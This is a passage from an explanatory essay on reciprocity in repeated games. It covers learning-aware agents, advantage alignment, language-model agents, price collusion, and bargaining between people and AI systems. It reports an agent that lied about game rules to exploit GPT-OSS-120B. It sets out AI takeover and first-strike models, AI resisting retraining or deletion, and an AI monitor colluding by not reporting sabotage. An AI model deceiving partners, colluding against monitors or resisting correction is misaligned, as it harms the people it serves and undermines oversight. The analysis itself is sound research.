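| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A LOLA agent outscores a naive learner, though the naive learner also does better than it would against another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, but this lowered both agents' scores. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence of robustness, because an adversary could search for weaknesses by methods other than taking small steps.

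### Where LOLA breaks down

The original version of LOLA requires access to the other agent's parameters. In the game Coins, LOLA agents with this access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but agents that had to infer the parameters from the other's behaviour did so only about 60% of the time. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Each may press ahead, expecting the other to adapt, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) identifies this as the reason LOLA can miss outcomes where learning should settle. In *COLA* (2022), Willi, Letcher and colleagues trained agents whose assumptions about each other's updates were correct, but proved that this does not solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents came close to the highest possible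 total payoff but did not learn tit for tat, so the high total is little evidence of how they would treat an attacker.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that LOLA agents cooperated when they predicted a few of each other's updates but scored badly when they predicted many, because they tried to extort each other. When the researchers trained a new naive learner against one of these agents, the agent extorted it into unfair cooperation.

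Finally, LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters require about a hundred times as much computation. This rules out ordinary LOLA for language models, which have billions of parameters.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving an agent a memory that spans many matches with the same partner. The agent can watch the partner change between matches, and its training rewards it for its total score over the whole series. It doesn't need the partner's parameters or a formula for how the partner learns.

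Agents trained in this way against naive learners became extortioners. They first got the naive learners to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the series. But when two extortioners trained against each other, both became cooperative. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies suggest a reason. An extortioner takes an unfair share, but its partner still scores higher by cooperating, so each agent would have had an incentive to learn to cooperate.

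Learning-aware agents cooperated reliably only in groups that included both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Extorting naive learners earned more than constant defection, so the agents had a reason to stop always defecting. Playing against other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. In a group without naive learners, the agents never stopped defecting against each other.

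*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a simpler set-up. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against memory-one strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. They weren't told whom they were facing, so to score well they had to work out the opponent's strategy during the match and adapt, much as Downing tried to do in Axelrod's first tournament.

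The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended up defecting against each other if the researchers removed the fixed strategies from training or revealed the opponent's identity at the start of each match. With either change, the agents no longer needed to learn about their opponent as they played.

That ability also made them exploitable. The researchers froze an agent that had trained only against the fixed strategies, then trained a new agent against it. With one training method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points a round, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation. With the other, it averaged about 0.9, but still earned more than the frozen agent. Weis and colleagues argue that this weakness makes cooperation emerge, because two agents that can extort each other push each other towards cooperating. But when two extortioners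 trained together with the first method, some pairs began to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

Early in training, these agents only partly followed the three rules. They opened by trying to extort their opponent, and they often defected against fixed strategies that did not respond like tit for tat, so an unconditional cooperator would have had little protection.

### Advantage alignment

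Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to teach reciprocity. It uses the "advantage" of an action, meaning how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. A naive learner makes actions more likely when they have a positive advantage for itself. Advantage alignment replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ with

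A₁ + βδ × G × A₂,

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, G is the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, δ is the discount on later rewards and β sets the strength of the effect. G works like a running balance of how well the relationship has gone for the agent. When it is positive, the agent learns to favour actions that help the other player, and when it is negative, actions that hurt the other player.

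For example, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for Alice and +1 for Bob, and that defecting has the opposite effects. With β = 1 and δ = 0.9, the adjusted values are:

| How Alice has done so far | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Well (G = 2) | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Badly (G = −2) | −2.3 | 2.3 |

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term has a similar form, containing products of the two players' advantages. Their agents learned something close to tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In Coins, they cooperated with one another and avoided exploitation by constant defectors. In a sample match of a game about dividing items, however, two of them defected at first and came to cooperate only gradually, so the method doesn't guarantee a nice strategy. G also doesn't distinguish an attack from an accident, since it depends only on how well the agent did.

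### Training language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families to maximise their own reward. Every model became greedy in all three games tested, including the prisoner's dilemma, where the models had at first cooperated some of the time. The habits they had learned from human text did not protect them from the usual slide into defection.

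The other two games involve dividing items that the players value differently. Each round of Trust-and-Split has ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player is dealt a rock, paper or scissors card that the other can't see, and the player with the winning card values the coins more. They exchange messages and then propose at the same time how many coins to take. If both tell the truth and leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both claim everything, they split the coins and each averages 27.5. The other game has several kinds of item, both players know all the values, and they can't exchange messages.

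The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, with advantage alignment and had it play against earlier versions of itself so that it met more varied opponents. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs, with the first player's score first.

| First player v. second player | Items, no messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish v. selfish | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
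| Cooperative v. selfish | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment v. itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment v. selfish | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment v. cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

An agent trained with advantage alignment loses very little to a selfish player. In Trust-and-Split, it earns 1.3 points less than it would by being selfish too, while an unconditional cooperator earns 10 points less. The selfish player earns 30 points against this agent and could earn more by cooperating, so it has a reason to change. The agent is provocable but not entirely nice, because it takes more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators.

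Tests against fixed opponents may miss weaknesses that an agent trained to exploit them would find, so Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a frozen opponent. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. New agents trained against the advantage-alignment agents learned to cooperate instead. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a good score against agents that always defect, although it covers only one way of searching for an exploit.

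The training itself was less dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. The method also needs each player's rewards during training, which rival companies might not share. Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other games.

Language models can also learn to manipulate partners that are still learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that trained models steered other models' learning to their own advantage in several repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In other games, the same approach led to results that benefited both players.

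### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned habits that work only with those partners. Melting Pot, a collection of simulated multiplayer games, tests for this by placing copies of a trained agent among unfamiliar players.

In the game Commons Harvest, seven players eat apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never if none do. Each player gains by eating quickly, but if everyone does so, the bushes die. Duque and colleagues tested five copies of an agent trained with their method, advantage alignment, alongside two exploiters that ate without restraint. They scored the copies' average harvest on a scale where a random player gets 0 and an agent trained at length to exploit the others gets 1. Advantage alignment scored 1.63 over two scenarios, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. Its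 agents also kept more bushes alive for longer, despite the exploiters. However, the result comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

The 2024 Concordia contest extended this kind of test to language models. Entrants designed agents for situations described in words, such as negotiations and collective action problems, and the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners and in new situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Enforcing a norm often means punishing someone who breaks it, so this weakness also concerns the second rule.

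### When cooperation harms customers

Two firms that sell similar products play a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. The public usually wants the firms to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperation between pricing algorithms can be a problem for this reason, and that researchers may need to learn how to prevent it.

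*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. To find out what sustained the high prices, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and after a period of low prices both gradually returned to the high ones.

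The programs had learned to retaliate and then forgive. As with Prudent Pavlov, a temporary punishment can deter attacks if players give future payoffs enough weight. The firms benefit, but their customers pay more, and the firms' payoffs don't include the customers' losses.

These programs were independent learners, so independent learning doesn't always end in mutual defection. According to Duque and colleagues, a 2023 study showed that independent learners can also arrive at win-stay, lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma if they start with optimistic estimates of each move's payoff. The optimism presumably keeps them trying cooperation long enough to learn its benefits.

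Language models can reach high prices without this long process of trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The agents seem to have refrained from undercutting each other partly to avoid a price war.

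## What does this imply for dealings between people and AI systems with different values?

Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. If a capable system ended up with other goals, people could perhaps still live alongside it, since reciprocity can sustain cooperation between players who care only about their own scores. But in most of the games described so far, the players met repeatedly, neither could destroy the other, each could see the other's moves (if imperfectly), and both agreed on which move was the attack. Dealings between people and AI systems may not meet these conditions.

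### Gains from compromise

Groups with different values can often do better by compromising than by fighting for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. The side that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, can impose its values on the future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

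Instead, the welfarists could agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. If each side values this outcome at 60, both gain 10 points. Both can gain because they care most about different things, and neither needs any sympathy for the other's aims. No compromise could benefit both sides if their values were exact opposites.

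The terms of a deal depend on each side's power. A side with an 80% chance of winning a conflict would reject a deal that gave it 60% of what is at stake, even if the deal looked fair. Some agents would also refuse an even split with an equally strong opponent. If an agent values resources by the square of their amount, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much to it as all of it, so it prefers a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

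The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) suggests, as a rule of thumb, helping people with other values when doing so hurts your own goals only a little, and stopping if they work against yours. Its example is a fair attended by fan clubs of two rival text editors. An hour organising the fair brings each club 10 sign-ups, while an hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and its rival none. Each club considers the other's editor harmful, so it counts one point for each of its own sign-ups and subtracts half a point for each of its rival's.

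This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each club scores 10 if both help to organise and 7.5 if neither does. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. If the fair may take place again, the earlier formulas for grim trigger and tit for tat give the same answer for how likely another fair must be for it to be worthwhile to keep helping.

| Points a club loses per rival sign-up | Each club's score if both help | Each club's score if neither helps | Chance of another fair needed |
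|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 50% |
| One half | 10 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The more the clubs resent each other's success, the longer they need to expect the relationship to last. In the bottom row the game is zero-sum, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

### Replacing one contest with many trades

Tomasik describes the race to build AGI as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although he notes that the parties can cooperate or defect at many steps. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal change that would lead people and AI systems to deal with each other more repeatedly. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, which gives the system reason to resist. In their model, each side can try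 to disable the other permanently or leave it alone. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A peace treaty would not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. A law against deleting AI systems might not solve it either. Suppose owners could still make an AI work for them, but the law guaranteed the AI a minimum payoff. The AI would need at least 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions could be met if the total were 5,000, but not if it were 3,999.

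Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, for example. Without an enforceable contract, this trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, since either side could take what it was promised and give nothing back. With a contract, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain and get 3 each. That is far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends the game, whereas trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

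That count assumes the trades are certain to happen. If each is followed by another with probability δ, the expected total exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more trades, but no number of trades is enough if the discount is too large. They acknowledge that the argument also fails if the number of trades is fixed in advance.

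Even with a long future of trade, mutual attack is still an equilibrium alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The new game is therefore a stag hunt. Suppose the other side will either attack at once or never attack. If future trade is worth 10,000 to you, staying peaceful has the higher expected payoff when the other side has more than about a 17% chance of being peaceful. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance has to be above 91%.

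A later extension of the model returns to a single round but assumes that the two sides already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, AI manages systems such as supply chains and power grids, while people still run the power plants and data centres. With deep dependence, the AI also relies on people for maintenance and raw materials. The table lists people's payoffs first.

| | Neither attacks | Only people attack | Only the AI attacks | Both attack |
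|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,000, 3,000 | 5,000, 0 | 0, 5,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Moderate dependence | 3,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 0 | 0, 4,000 | 500, 500 |
| Deep dependence | 4,000, 4,000 | 2,000, 0 | 0, 3,000 | 500, 500 |

With moderate dependence, people would rather not attack a peaceful AI. But the AI still does better by attacking, whatever people do, so people expect an attack and attack as well. Peace is an equilibrium only when dependence is deep, and even then mutual attack is one too.

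There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the players in the model can remove each other for good with a single attack, which these groups could hardly expect to do.

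### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

Their main reply is that an AI could gain from trade even if it were better than people at every task. They compare it to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour but charges $300. Hiring the accountant saves her $200, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, it would have reason to take the energy and let them starve.

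This shows that a much stronger AI could still gain from trade. But for trade to keep the peace, the AI has to gain more from it than it could take by force. This condition doesn't arise for the lawyer, who cannot simply seize the accountant's savings.

An expected shift in power can also undermine a deal. Suppose the two sides in Tomasik's race agree on the compromise worth 60 to each, but one of them will later have a 99% chance of winning a fight. By then it will expect 99 from fighting and 60 from keeping the deal. The other side can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now, while its chances are still even. Salib and Goldstein argue that growing gains from trade would avoid this problem, but that again depends on the stronger side continuing to need the weaker one.

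A decisive first strike, as in the earlier example, would leave the victim no later chance to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible deterrent, a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI valued if the AI took over. This would act like grim trigger, so a false alarm could be disastrous.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bargain between people and a young AI they can still shut down. The people let it become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and in return it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise.

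Yudkowsky and Soares view human honour as a shortcut that evolution happened to produce. Keeping promises is useful among people who will deal with each other again, but evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a mind that kept promises only when its reputation was at stake. They think training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even among people, honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. They give the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, when the Europeans were effectively in the last round of the game.

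An AI without a sense of honour might still keep its word for practical reasons, but a superintelligence would have no such reasons, because people could no longer punish it. Even if the AI could bind its future self before it became superintelligent, that would not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory whose reckless competitor is two months from building an AI that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a deal, but people could not tell a binding commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

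They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. You should buy only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But a dishonest salesman who sees that you can't tell the difference will bring out a broken car.

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, courts would enforce each trade and both sides would want the trading to continue, so the proposal does not rely on honour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training taught them to talk like honourable people. The two accounts therefore mostly concern AIs at different levels of power, but they conflict over what happens in between. Salib and Goldstein think that people could have something to offer long after AI surpasses them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to drop its agreements once it can do so safely.

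### Why rational agents might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if there was another outcome that all the parties would have preferred. They ask why intelligent agents would ever end up in such a conflict.

One reason is private information. In Tomasik's race, suppose each side secretly has some reason to think that its chance of winning is 70%. Both then reject the compromise worth 60, although their true chances can't add up to more than 100%. They may not be able to solve this by telling each other the truth, because the stronger side gets better terms, which gives each side a motive to exaggerate its strength. Proving that strength can also reduce it. For example, an AI that revealed a security flaw it could exploit would give people the chance to fix it.

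*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such failures are especially likely between people and AGI. AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. It also predicts commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer a bargain but neither can trust the other to keep it, for example because their relative power is changing.

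AI systems might be better than people at solving both problems. An AI could let others inspect a copy of itself to see what it knows and how it would act, although they would need to be sure the copy was genuine. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that can read each other and reveal private information only under certain conditions. For example, a program might reveal a weakness only to another program that had committed not to exploit it.

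Better information and firmer commitments would not prevent every conflict. Agents can fail to coordinate on one of several acceptable outcomes, as in the disputes about fairness described earlier, and some agents might want conflict for its own sake.

### Kindness that does not wait for return

All these arguments are for cooperating only on certain terms. Early Christians came closer to always cooperating. They cared for pagans as well as for one another, and some risked their lives nursing plague victims. The emperor Julian, who opposed them, complained that they supported the pagan poor as well as their own. A strategy like this is easy to exploit in a tournament, yet Christianity spread through the empire.

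Several explanations are possible. Kindness to outsiders may have attracted converts, and such a demanding way of life may have discouraged all but the most committed. A group that tolerates free riders also doesn't have to spend effort policing them. The usual models leave most of this out. In them, for example, kindness cannot convert a constant defector.

Other groups fared worse. The Quakers who governed Pennsylvania gave up power in the 1750s rather than fight a war, and crusaders and inquisitors destroyed the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect. Because people remember the groups that survived, one success is weak evidence of how often unconditional kindness works.

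Kindness might work less well with an AI. People often feel grateful and indebted even when they have nothing more to gain, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, but an AI might not. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a law against deletion, kindness is dangerous. If people left the AI alone instead of exploiting it, its payoff would be 5,000 for attacking and only 3,000 for keeping the peace.

Some kindness requires little sacrifice, however. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people should keep their promises to AI systems, whatever they expect in return. They object to users who promised ChatGPT money for better answers and never meant to pay.

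### Cooperation that leaves people out

AI systems can also cooperate with each other at people's expense, as the pricing programs did. Suppose a company uses one AI to check another's work for sabotage. If the two systems share a goal that the company doesn't, the checker can cooperate with the other system by not reporting the sabotage it finds.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent AIs could make binding deals with each other by examining each other's reasoning, much as the programs described earlier cooperate after reading each other's code. People could not join such deals, because they can't examine an AI's reasoning well enough to verify that it will keep its side. Making AI systems better at cooperating in general could therefore leave people worse off, unless people can observe the deals and refuse them.

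### Testing the arguments against the four conditions

| Argument | Repeated meetings | Comparable power | Visible acts | Shared idea of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise between groups | Common, but not in a race with one winner | Sets the terms, so a weak side gets little | It is hard to tell a concession from something the other side would have done anyway | Doubtful if each group sees the other's success as harm |
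| Trade under contract | Yes, if trade is likely to continue | Needed, or the stronger side can take more than it would earn | Deliveries are visible, but preparations to attack may not be | Courts can define a breach of contract |
| A weak AI's promise about what it will do when strong | No, since it can break the promise when no later round matters | No | No, since people can't see how the later system will decide | Uncertain, since the AI may interpret the promise differently |
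| Deals between AIs that read each other | Not needed | Each must be able to examine the other | Yes for the AIs, but not for people | Possible between the AIs, but people may define harm differently |
| Unconditional kindness | Gives time to win the other side over | A strong enemy can destroy a kind group | Needed if kindness is to attract others | Not needed, since kindness does not depend on who attacked |

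The last condition is easy to overlook. Salib and Goldstein count retiring or retraining a model as an attack, because either can stop an AI from achieving its goals. A developer may regard both as routine maintenance. If the AI resisted, the developer would probably see an unprovoked attack and respond with stronger measures, and each side would only be retaliating by its own standard.
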